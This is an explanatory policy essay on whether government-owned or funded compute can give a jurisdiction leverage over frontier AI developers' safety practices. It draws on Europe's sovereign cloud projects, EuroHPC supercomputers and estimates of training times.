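# Can public compute investment give a jurisdiction leverage over frontier AI safety?

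## Compute, frontier models and what leverage means

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Public compute is the part that a government owns, co-owns, or has bought the right to use and allocate. Governments in many parts of the world now invest in it through supercomputers, AI data centres and sovereign clouds (cloud services meant to be free of foreign legal or operational control). They do so mainly to support scientific research, to help domestic firms, and because they are uneasy about relying on foreign suppliers. Some governments also hope for a say in how companies build and release the most capable models.

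That hope concerns the safety practices of a small group of frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Safety practices are what these companies do to find and limit a model's dangers, including testing, outside evaluation, security, monitoring, incident reporting and sometimes delaying a release. Whether a government that holds chips could get such a company to do more of this than it would have done anyway depends on what the chips are for, who else has them, and how much losing access to them would hurt the company.

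### What AI chips do

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer runs data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and an AI chip can do vast numbers of these operations at once. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips working in sync on one model, and the links between them matter a great deal.

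Producing a single answer with a finished model, which is called inference, takes far less compute than training the model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated that one copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But a popular model runs in many copies all day, and they concluded that inference already used most of the world's AI compute.

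The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one such multiplication or addition. A total in FLOP gives the size of a training run, while FLOP per second gives the speed of a chip. Converting between them is simple arithmetic. Sastry and colleagues took the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, at a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, and assumed that developers get about 30% of that in practice. On those figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 39,000 H100s busy for a hundred days. At the rental price they used, $5.60 per chip-hour, the bill comes to a little over $500 million. (10²⁶ was the size at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, made companies report their training runs to the government.)

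Because chips differ, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts each chip by its maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision calculation common in AI. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because how well a chip serves users also depends on memory and communication between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for both. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

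### Why so few firms train frontier models

More compute has fairly reliably produced better models. A model's error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase together, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Developers responded by buying more compute. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in thirteen years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by spending more.

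Training frontier models soon cost more than a university or a start-up could raise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times the compute of its GPT-2, and that a second jump of that size was possible by 2030. That jump would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He thought governing the frontier therefore meant governing five to ten companies.

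The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them, however, and this matters for public compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* counts five very large cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) as owning 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at that date, out of about 16 million in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. Google DeepMind cannot use a large part of the compute its parent company owns, because Google rents it to others or needs it elsewhere.

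A government that offers compute to a frontier developer enters a rental market with several huge suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of just one family of chips, the TPUs that Google designs with Broadcom, came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. A public machine of 100,000 H100-equivalents would equal a twentieth of those shipments.

### The case for governing AI through compute

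Chips are among the easiest AI inputs for a government to control. Sastry and colleagues, from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, made the general case in February 2024. A large cluster draws too much power to hide easily. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and only a handful of companies make the advanced ones. Data and algorithms lack these properties, since anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost.

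From this they derived three things a government might do: see who is able to train what (visibility), direct computing power towards some uses and away from others (allocation), and withhold it from those who break rules (enforcement). One of their proposals is close to what governments now hope to achieve with public compute. A developer planning a large deployment would have to hand over audit results before a cloud provider could supply the capacity. They did not want to leave that decision to the providers, who make money by selling capacity. Belfield went further and suggested that only developers who accept oversight should be able to gather enough chips for a frontier training run.

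The paper acknowledges that compute controls have limits. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute needed for any fixed level of capability each year, so controls stop covering older capabilities even while they still work at the frontier. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. Researchers had also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download, with one chip and $200. The controls themselves could threaten privacy and commercial secrets, and could concentrate too much power in the hands of officials. Belfield conceded that his own scheme would be much less useful if scaling stopped producing better models or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

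A more basic difficulty for public compute is that most of this case applies to governments with authority over the chip supply chain or the big cloud companies. A government that buys 50,000 chips is a customer, so it can deny people access to those chips but gains no say over the other 16 million.

### Five ways for a state to hold compute

Even that limited power varies with the form of the deal. The rights below are the usual ones, but a contract can add to or remove them.

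| Form | What the state can normally do | What it normally cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the machine | Choose the users, set conditions, check how they use it, cut them off | Make chips or spare parts arrive if a foreign government blocks them |
| Co-owning it | Vote on the access rules and allocate its own share of the hours | Shut a user out of the other owners' share |
| Buying time on it | Allocate the hours it has paid for, with conditions | Control the provider's remaining capacity, or keep the hours when the contract ends |
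| Subsidising it | Attach conditions to the money and claim it back after a breach | Choose the users, unless the funding agreement gives it that right |
| Hosting a private site | Apply its laws on land, power, tax and security | Allocate any hours |

Strictly speaking, public compute is only the capacity that the public sector owns, co-owns or purchases. Real projects mix the forms. Private investors are expected to provide most of the funding for the European Union's planned AI gigafactories, for instance, and the public side's rights depend on the terms it negotiates.

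Subsidies that give researchers credits to spend with an existing cloud company are quick and need no new institution, as Sastry and colleagues observed, but they can strengthen the largest providers. That may suit the country where those providers are based, but it can deepen the dependence that other countries meant to reduce with the spending.

A government's formal rights over compute can also exceed its practical control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, ownership, compliance) from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A ministry may own a supercomputer and still depend on a contractor to tell it what a user is running.

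### Leverage and its look-alikes

For AI safety, leverage is the ability to make a developer adopt a safety practice it would not otherwise have adopted, because refusing would be worse for it than complying. A compute programme can fall short of this demanding definition and still do well by other standards.

Hosting supercomputers does not by itself give a jurisdiction leverage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, but cautioned that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are open to distant customers over the cloud. Singh and Sengupta (2025) similarly argue in *Sovereign AI* that India risks building "sovereign inputs", such as public computing sites, without "sovereign outcomes", meaning lasting control over how models behave. Prestige, such as a high place in a supercomputer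 ranking, gives even less leverage. The industrial benefits are real, but they do not oblige a frontier developer to do anything. Start-ups get cheaper computing time, researchers can run experiments they could not otherwise afford, and some of them may stay in the country.

The classic account of leverage comes from the study of trade. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains power over a trading partner from its ability to stop the trade. The harder it would be for the partner to find another buyer or supplier, the greater the power. The volume of trade is therefore a poor guide to this power. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions on modern data and found that China has outsized influence over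 its partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

Hirschman later came to see his account as incomplete. In *Beyond asymmetry*, his 1978 critique of his own book, he pointed out that the weaker side usually cares more about the relationship than the stronger side does, and so works harder to escape it. On this view, dependence tends to weaken once the stronger side uses it as leverage. For example, Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting China off from advanced chips strengthened its reasons to build a supply chain without American involvement.

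Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, describe the power a state gains from authority over the hubs of a global network. This power doesn't depend on a big market or on one country's reliance on another. Many global networks run through a few hubs because each new member gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their main case is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. It grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016, and a bank cut off from it had no comparable alternative.

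They argue that a state needs laws and institutions that let it act, as well as authority over the hub. The United States had both in finance, provided its allies agreed. It could make internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut another country off. They add that a commodity with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure probably falls outside the theory.

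AI compute seems to lie somewhere between a chokepoint and an ordinary market. Advanced chipmaking looks like a chokepoint, but renting finished chips looks more like an ordinary market, though a concentrated one that is often short of supply. A public supercomputer has to compete in that rental market.

### A test for leverage

These ideas fit into one inequality. It is a deliberate simplification made for the purposes of this subject, and none of the authors above proposed it. A developer gives way when

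q(1 − s)V > C

C is what the safety practice costs the developer. V is the value of what the government can withhold, minus what the developer pays for it, and q is the chance that the government would really withhold it. The variable s is the share of V that the developer could replace elsewhere. Hirschman's point about alternative suppliers concerns s, which is close to zero at a chokepoint. Farrell and Newman's point about institutions concerns q.

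In a hypothetical example, a developer uses a public machine that is worth €100 million a year to it. It could replace 80% of that value by renting elsewhere, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would carry out a threat to end its access. Its expected loss from refusing a government request is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × €100 million, or €10 million. It would agree to an outside evaluation that costs it €4 million, but not to a three-month release delay that costs it €300 million. It would refuse the delay even if the threat were certain and it had no alternative, because it would then lose only €100 million. If new data centres let the developer replace 97% of the value, its expected loss would fall to €1.5 million, less than the €4 million cost of the evaluation, so it would refuse that too.

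Conditions on access to public machines work as in this example. V is the value of the computing time, and s changes with the rental market, so the same machine gives more leverage in a shortage than in a glut.

With hosting, timing matters most. Before construction starts, s is high because a company can take its plans to another country. Once it has spent money on buildings and a grid connection, s falls. It falls furthest for training, which Cruzes rates as the least portable kind of AI work because thousands of chips have to stay synchronised; inference is easier to move, though it needs to stay fairly near its users. But a government that shuts down a large data centre also loses jobs, tax revenue and computing capacity, and q falls because the developer knows this.

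Market size also contributes to V, and can contribute far more than public compute. Suppose the developer makes €3 billion a year from customers in the jurisdiction and could recover 10% of that elsewhere. With a one-in-five chance of exclusion, its expected loss is €540 million, enough to obtain the delayed release that the public machine could not. The recoverable share, s, is low because customers lost in one country do not reappear in another. It is above zero because a developer short of chips can use those that served the lost customers to serve others. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that places duties on providers of general-purpose models, relies on this leverage from market size.

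Two further kinds of public investment mainly affect q. The first is the staff and machines to test models, which let a government tell whether a developer has done what it promised. A threat to punish a breach means little if the government cannot detect one. The second is a fallback, a domestic model good enough for hospitals, offices and ministries to switch to, which reduces the harm to the government's own public if it carries out the threat. Neither investment gives the government anything more to offer or withhold, so if V is tiny or s is close to one, the threat remains small even when it is more believable.

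The test treats each demand as a separate deal, but companies may not. A developer that expects a small demand to be followed by larger ones has reason to refuse the small one, so its C is effectively higher than the accounts would show. The test also ignores influence that involves no threat. Officials can persuade. Government scientists can find a fault that the developer's own staff missed, or work out a better way of testing that companies adopt because it is useful to them, and C may then be close to zero or even negative. Such influence is not leverage, but a government with little to withhold may find it more productive.

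## Europe's attempts to build its own cloud

Hirschman expected the dependent side of a trading relationship to work hardest at escaping its dependence. European governments have been trying to escape their dependence on American cloud companies for well over a decade. A cloud is a stock of computers, with the software for using them, that customers rent over a network. A government that wanted to attach safety conditions to compute might reasonably start by building its own cloud.

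European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied a draft cloud law in June 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70%. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have about 2% each. European providers sold more cloud services every year, but the market grew much faster.

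### Two French clouds

The first big attempt was Andromède, a French project in which the government planned to put €150 million into a shared server service that would cut costs for ministries and companies. According to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*, the French technology groups that the government had called on could not agree on a joint company, so they split the money. The telecoms operator Orange and the defence company Thales created Cloudwatt, while the operator SFR and the computer maker Bull created Numergy. Each pair added €150 million of its own.

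In 2012, two companies with roughly €225 million each set out to sell much the same services to the same customers, but neither could find buyers. Orange eventually took over one venture, Cloudwatt, and SFR took over the other. Orange shut Cloudwatt down in early 2020.

France had supplied its cloud companies with capital, while the American government bought services from its own. In 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon a $600 million cloud contract, and larger contracts for several American companies followed. According to the European Commission, these orders gave the companies fixed revenue and pushed them to develop very secure services, which they then sold in Europe. European providers never received comparable orders.

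### Gaia-X and the quarrel over its members

Gaia-X, which the German government announced in 2019 and France joined in 2020, was planned as a federation of existing cloud providers, which avoided the cost of building a rival to Amazon. Providers would keep their own data centres and agree on common ways to describe their services, prove their identity and move a customer's data between them. A customer could then combine several small European providers and get something nearly as broad as an American cloud. The GSM standard for mobile phones was a good precedent, because it let many European firms sell specialised products across the continent.

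The project never had a construction budget. Members' fees paid for the association, and national governments gave grants for pilot projects.

The quarrel was about who could join. The association admitted foreign companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and China's Huawei and Alibaba, but reserved its board seats for firms with headquarters in Europe. Supporters of admitting them argued that a standard would be useless if it excluded the clouds most Europeans already used. Opponents thought it absurd to let the dominant companies help write rules meant to reduce dependence on them. Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, left in late 2021.

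Gaia-X produced a rulebook, graded labels, software for checking them, and data-sharing projects in particular industries, but no pool of capacity that a large customer could rent instead of Amazon's. The membership dispute was probably only part of the reason. The European Commission observes that European providers did not pool their resources as the telecoms industry had. Instead, they formed partnerships with the American companies, concentrated on one region, or specialised in one layer of the service. A common standard made it easier for them to cooperate, but gave them little reason to do so rather than resell Microsoft's services.

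### A certificate that nobody could agree on

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began work in 2019 on a certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS. It would allow a provider to pass one security test and sell throughout the EU, instead of being tested again in each country. The scheme needed little money, only the consent of the member states.

France wanted the highest grade of the certificate to require immunity from foreign law as well as good security. It already had a national scheme, SecNumCloud, that combines strict technical tests with limits on foreign control. Drafts of the certificate from 2022 included an immunity requirement. Countries including the Netherlands and Ireland objected because it would have shut American providers out of the top grade. France objected in turn when a March 2024 draft dropped the requirement.

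The EU had still not adopted the certificate by June 2026, seven years after the work began. The technical part was finished, and the European standards bodies had published it as specifications. The delay was over the political question of whether a service can count as secure if a foreign government has power over its owner. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would have the certificate cover technical security, on which work is to resume, and a different law cover sovereignty.

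### State aid for cloud software

EU law generally restricts subsidies to companies, but governments may jointly fund an "important project of common European interest" if the Commission approves it. In December 2023 the Commission approved one for cloud infrastructure and services, IPCEI-CIS. Seven member states could give up to €1.2 billion to 19 companies, and the Commission expected this to attract about €1.4 billion in private investment.

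The companies are developing open software that lets a customer run work across many providers, from large data centres to small machines near the user. The exemption covers research and first industrial use, so the subsidy cannot simply pay for a large commercial cloud, which limits its effect on market share even if the software is good. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, several times the project's total public and private budget.

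Much of the work on IPCEI-CIS is still under way, so it is too early to call the project a failure. But the European Commission doesn't seem to expect it to change the market by itself. The Commission's central forecast without new laws assumes that IPCEI-CIS continues and that European providers still have 15% of the market in 2036, or 17% in the optimistic version.

### American software under European ownership

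While these projects struggled, companies worked out a compromise that they often sell as "trusted cloud". A European company owns and runs the service, and an American company supplies the software. Orange and the consultancy Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft services in France. In Luxembourg, the telecoms operator Proximus and the data-centre company LuxConnect own Clarence, which uses Google technology. Typically, European staff operate the data centres, the European partner controls the security layer, and auditors can inspect the core software.

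The arrangement is meant to protect customers from two American laws. The CLOUD Act lets American courts order a provider under their jurisdiction to hand over data in criminal cases, wherever the data is stored. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American communications providers to help it gather intelligence on foreigners abroad. A Microsoft representative testified under oath to the French Senate that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities. Storing the data in Frankfurt or Paris does not solve this, because the laws apply to the company that holds it.

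European ownership gives a cloud provider only partial protection from American law. A European provider with enough business in the United States may also fall under the CLOUD Act. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, runs Microsoft software for German public offices. The interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg has warned that this application software remains subject to the CLOUD Act and that someone could obtain data without the customer noticing. Ownership can also change. The American company Kyndryl planned to buy Solvinity, the Dutch provider whose cloud supports the digital identity service that 16.5 million people use to reach their tax office and other departments.

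Foreign law can also interrupt the service itself. The European Commission cites the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to a service after coming under US sanctions. A joint venture could keep its existing machines running in such a dispute. But if the United States barred the supplier from sending updates, much as its export controls led to the withdrawal of American AI models in June 2026, the software would slowly become outdated and unsafe. A trusted cloud therefore gives its customers time to move elsewhere but leaves them dependent on the American supplier in the long run.

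### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's latest plan, the Cloud and AI Development Act, relies much more on public purchasing. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, after repeated delays. *Google, Amazon, Microsoft face further delay* (Newman, 2026) reported another postponement that May amid debate over how to define cloud sovereignty. The Commission's internal review board took three rounds to approve the supporting analysis (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2026).

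In part of the draft, the Commission proposes faster permits and special building zones to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. This plan is separate from the AI gigafactories, which are meant for very large AI workloads.

The other part defines four levels of sovereignty. The table lists the main conditions for each level, as described in the impact assessment, and the Commission's estimate of how many public-sector uses would need it.

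| Level | Who may control the provider | Who could probably qualify now | Share of public-sector uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, if a company established in the EU runs the service from the EU | The big American providers | 70% |
| 2 | A European owner, or a foreign one that can show its government cannot reach the data or disrupt the service | Joint ventures running American software | 20% |
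| 3 | A European owner, with an exception for countries that have put specific safeguards in place | European providers that pass the security tests | 9% |
| 4 | A European owner with effective control of the software too | A few new European services | 1% |

Each member state would have to assess its public services at least once every four years and decide which level each use requires. A water company might put payroll on a level 1 cloud and its water-monitoring system on a stricter one. Public buyers would have to follow the assessment unless they could justify an exception, but they could not demand a service that nobody sells yet.

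Providers could assess themselves for level 1. For the three higher levels, they would need an independent audit, a decision from a national authority that would be valid across the Union, and an EUCS certificate. These levels therefore depend on EUCS, which member states have failed to finish since 2019.

Public bodies would award extra points to bids that use European technology or strengthen European supply chains, at least for services on which the European Commission judges the EU to be dependent. These points would be "ancillary and non-decisive". Public bodies could also buy jointly to place larger orders. The Commission rejected a general "Buy European" rule because public bodies rely too heavily on foreign providers for it to work.

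The official targets for 2035 are that European providers have 30% of the market, double their present share, and that every highly critical public use runs on a sovereign service. The proposed rules seem unlikely to achieve the first target. American companies could supply level 1 services directly and their software could run level 2 services, and the Commission estimates that these two levels together cover 90% of public-sector uses. That estimate is rough, since it comes from discussions with three public authorities, supplemented by national estimates. It also counts uses rather than spending, and the most sensitive systems may be expensive. Still, it suggests that the protected market would be small.

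Warso and Irion (2026) similarly argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up an open European alternative, partly because the Commission treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk. The American technology industry objects for the opposite reason. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) sets out the Computer and Communications Industry Association's view that the sovereignty rules are unfair to foreign companies. Both complaints may be partly true, since a rule can discriminate against foreign firms in a tenth of cases and leave them dominant in the rest.

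The proposal is not yet law, because the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it. The Parliament had a draft report by November 2026, and its members said the law should give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The scope of the rules is already disputed. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that Connect Europe, a lobby for telecoms operators, liked the draft's general direction but warned against mandatory sovereignty requirements for private operators of critical services. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, and the Commission expects the measures to take effect in early 2029.

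### Customers came last

Most of the projects had too few committed customers, though they did not all fail for the same reason. Cloudwatt and Numergy had money and a clear idea of sovereignty (French ownership) but lacked buyers. Gaia-X had hundreds of interested members but no large order for them to fill together. Even now, cloud and AI computing services make up only about 3% of the technology contracts that EU public bodies advertise on the Union's tender portal.

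Money matters too, though it partly depends on demand, because investors finance data centres when they expect customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together invested around €12 billion in European infrastructure in 2020, far more than the French companies' budgets. The European Commission notes that analysts disagree about which problem comes first. Some say European providers lack customers because they are small, and others say they can grow only once they have large, stable customers. The American history favours the second view, although Amazon's cloud business also had a rich parent company and an early start, advantages that no European government could have arranged in 2012.

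European cloud providers lag more in the range of their services than in quality. The Commission finds that they do well at the basic services most customers use, such as storage, databases and virtual machines. The French company OVHcloud offers about 80 services, while Amazon offers more than 200, and European providers are weaker in ready-made AI tools and integrated data analysis. Customers can often fill the gaps by combining several providers, but their staff then have to learn several systems and make them work together. Many customers prefer to buy everything from one provider, and data-transfer fees and staff training then make it expensive to leave.

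Disagreement over sovereignty did the most damage after 2019, stalling the certificate and dividing Gaia-X. It also left "sovereign" without an agreed definition, and American companies soon began using the term. Amazon is investing €7.8 billion in a "European Sovereign Cloud", staffed by EU residents and separate from its other regions. The Commission found that Amazon charged about 15% more there than in its ordinary Frankfurt region for a sample of six services.

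France relied on capital alone to create two clouds, and both had few users. A government should therefore line up buyers before it pays for capacity, and settle what those buyers need before it asks companies to build it.

Defenders of these efforts reply that they mainly produced standards and purchasing rules, and that market share is the wrong way to judge them. This defence has some merit. The four levels follow years of argument over SecNumCloud, Gaia-X's labels and EUCS, and the Commission has already tried out similar definitions in its own €180 million purchase of sovereign cloud services. In a press release reproduced in Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), Gaia-X welcomed the 2026 proposal as an important step. Connect Europe (2026) also supports common criteria and the use of public demand, even though many telecoms operators had earlier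 settled for reselling American clouds.

In France, such rules have been slow to produce sales. The country has had sovereignty criteria for years, but few providers have obtained the SecNumCloud qualification. The government said in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that orders to qualified French providers through its main public cloud contract came to a little over €55 million. In October 2025, French state auditors concluded that the country was struggling to meet its ambitions for digital sovereignty, according to a passage the chair read out at an Assemblée nationale hearing. The defenders are right that the rules exist, but without large orders, they have not yet created a European alternative.

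### No conditions on AI models

None of these projects set a safety requirement for AI models. Andromède was about servers and came a decade before ChatGPT. The Gaia-X labels cover areas such as data protection, portability and security. EUCS is a cybersecurity certificate, and IPCEI-CIS pays for cloud software.

The "AI" in the 2026 proposal's name mostly refers to the computing services on which AI runs. The European Commission explicitly leaves AI systems out of the sovereignty levels because the AI Act already covers them. The nearest thing to a rule for AI developers is a ban, from level 2 upwards, on using data generated by the service to train AI systems run by foreign entities. The ban protects customers' data, but it does not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, admit outside evaluators or report incidents. Under the sovereignty rules, a company could therefore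 offer its model to a ministry through a level 1 American cloud without doing any of these things.

Governments could add such questions to their tenders, and a developer that refused to answer would lose public contracts. That threat would come from the state's purchasing power, so it would work just as well if the state owned no chips. The threat is still small, because cloud and AI computing make up about 3% of advertised technology contracts.

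## Europe's public supercomputers and their distance from the frontier

European governments have had more success buying supercomputers together than building a cloud together. Scientists were already competing for computing time, so the supercomputers avoided the shortage of customers that ruined Cloudwatt. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, founded in 2018 and based in Luxembourg, buys the machines. Data Center Dynamics describes it as a joint initiative of the EU, 35 European countries and private partners. If the EU wanted to offer or refuse a frontier developer computing time today, that time would have to be on EuroHPC's machines.

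### How EuroHPC buys and shares computers

EuroHPC chooses a host, usually a national computing centre, which provides the building, the power and the staff. The Union and the host's side share the cost. For the largest machines, the Union pays up to half, EuroHPC owns the computer and the host operates it. Smaller machines are jointly owned. Each side receives computing time roughly in proportion to what it paid, so EuroHPC does not control all the time even on the computers it owns.

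The three big machines of the first generation are LUMI in Kajaani, Finland, Leonardo in Bologna and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. JUPITER, which opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025, is much faster than any of them. All four contain thousands of AI chips, but they are general scientific computers that AI researchers share with climate modellers, physicists and chemists.

Researchers apply for the European Union's share of computing time through open calls, and expert reviewers rank the larger proposals on scientific merit. The host countries distribute their own share under national rules. A small allocation for testing code may last a few months, while a large research project typically gets a year. Successful applicants receive a budget of hours, and scheduling software fits their jobs in alongside other users' jobs. This works well for a physicist with one big simulation, but a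 company that trains and serves models all year would find it hard to plan around.

EuroHPC added the AI factories to make the system easier for AI developers to use. These are computing sites attached to its supercomputers, with staff who help users prepare data and adapt their software. EuroHPC chose the first seven in December 2024, at a cost of €1.5 billion in EU and national funding. According to Data Center Dynamics, the plan was to install five new AI-optimised supercomputers by the end of 2026, in Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Sweden. Spain would upgrade MareNostrum 5, and Greece would attach its factory to the DAEDALUS supercomputer. Two more rounds in 2025 brought the total to 19 factories.

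The factories are intended for small and medium-sized companies, researchers and start-ups, according to a policy brief from the European think tank interface. Frontier developers are not among the intended users. The 19 factories also don't add up to one very large computer, because they are hundreds of kilometres apart and a big training run needs its chips in sync. The public funding is small by industry standards too. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

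### How long JUPITER would take to train a model

The length of a training run is its size divided by the useful speed of the machine:

days = F ÷ (n × p × u × 86,400)

F is the size of the run in FLOP, n is the number of chips, and p is the peak speed of each chip. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of peak speed that developers achieve, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) puts JUPITER at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes 40% utilisation. On those figures, JUPITER performs about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, or 8.2 × 10²³ per day. The whole machine would need 12 days for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes a model poses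 systemic risk. It would need 122 days for 10²⁶ FLOP and more than three years for 10²⁷.

The same calculation works for the planned gigafactories, the larger of which must eventually have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. EU money can cover up to 17% of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. If the two together bought 34% of the time at such a site, the public would have the use of 34,000 chips on average. (The 34% is a share of the cost, so the hours it really buys will depend on the price.)

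The comparison in the last column below is with Meta's Prometheus site in the United States, which Epoch AI estimates had about 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026.

| Size of run | JUPITER (24,000) | Public share of a gigafactory (34,000) | Whole gigafactory (100,000) | Meta Prometheus (760,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 9 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 122 days | 86 days | 29 days | 4 days |
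| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 20 months | 14 months | 146 days | 19 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | 293 days | 38 days |

These times could be off by a factor of two in either direction. With the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues used, JUPITER would need 163 days instead of 122 for 10²⁶ FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs twice as fast, might cut the 122 days to 61. Large clusters also lose time to broken chips and slow connections, and it is far from certain that anyone could keep 760,000 chips at 40% utilisation on a single run.

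A bigger problem is the assumption that one user has all of JUPITER. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A research group with a generous budget of one million chip-hours could perform 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventieth of such a run. EuroHPC and the German authorities would have to exclude every other user for four months to give one developer the whole machine.

The gigafactories have a milder version of this problem, because the public's computing time will share the machines with commercial workloads. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large model, the operator must try to provide the resources in one undivided block, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", according to EuroHPC JU. An average of 34,000 chips therefore does not guarantee that 34,000 will be available whenever a training run needs them.

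A longer training run would not solve the problem either. A developer could in principle run JUPITER for three years, but someone who started two years later with better methods and faster chips would probably finish first with a better model. Epoch AI uses this kind of opportunity cost to estimate the longest training run worth attempting. The figures in the bottom left of the table are therefore theoretical calculations, not practical training times.

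### How much compute the frontier uses

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. JUPITER would need 20 months to repeat it. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that trend has continued, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP should be ordinary by now.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and thought outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its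 rivals, though he cannot see their figures.

If he is right, JUPITER could train some frontier models in about four months, even though it has only a thirtieth as many chips as Meta's largest site. This is the best evidence so far that Europe's disadvantage is smaller than the hardware gap suggests.

The scope of the disclosure is less clear. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first and largest one. But the disclosure covers only "most" models, which may not include the most capable ones. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and he considered 3 × 10²⁶ possible for Fable 5.0. These are an outsider's guesses. JUPITER would need a year to perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

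The final training run is also only a small part of a frontier developer's computing. Before committing to a run, the developer tests many designs at smaller scale and discards most of them. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, split roughly evenly between research and development and serving customers. Half of that is about 36 times the size of JUPITER.

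A single training run can be a misleading measure of the compute behind a model. GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra work on the later stages of training brought larger gains. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute in total, including experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

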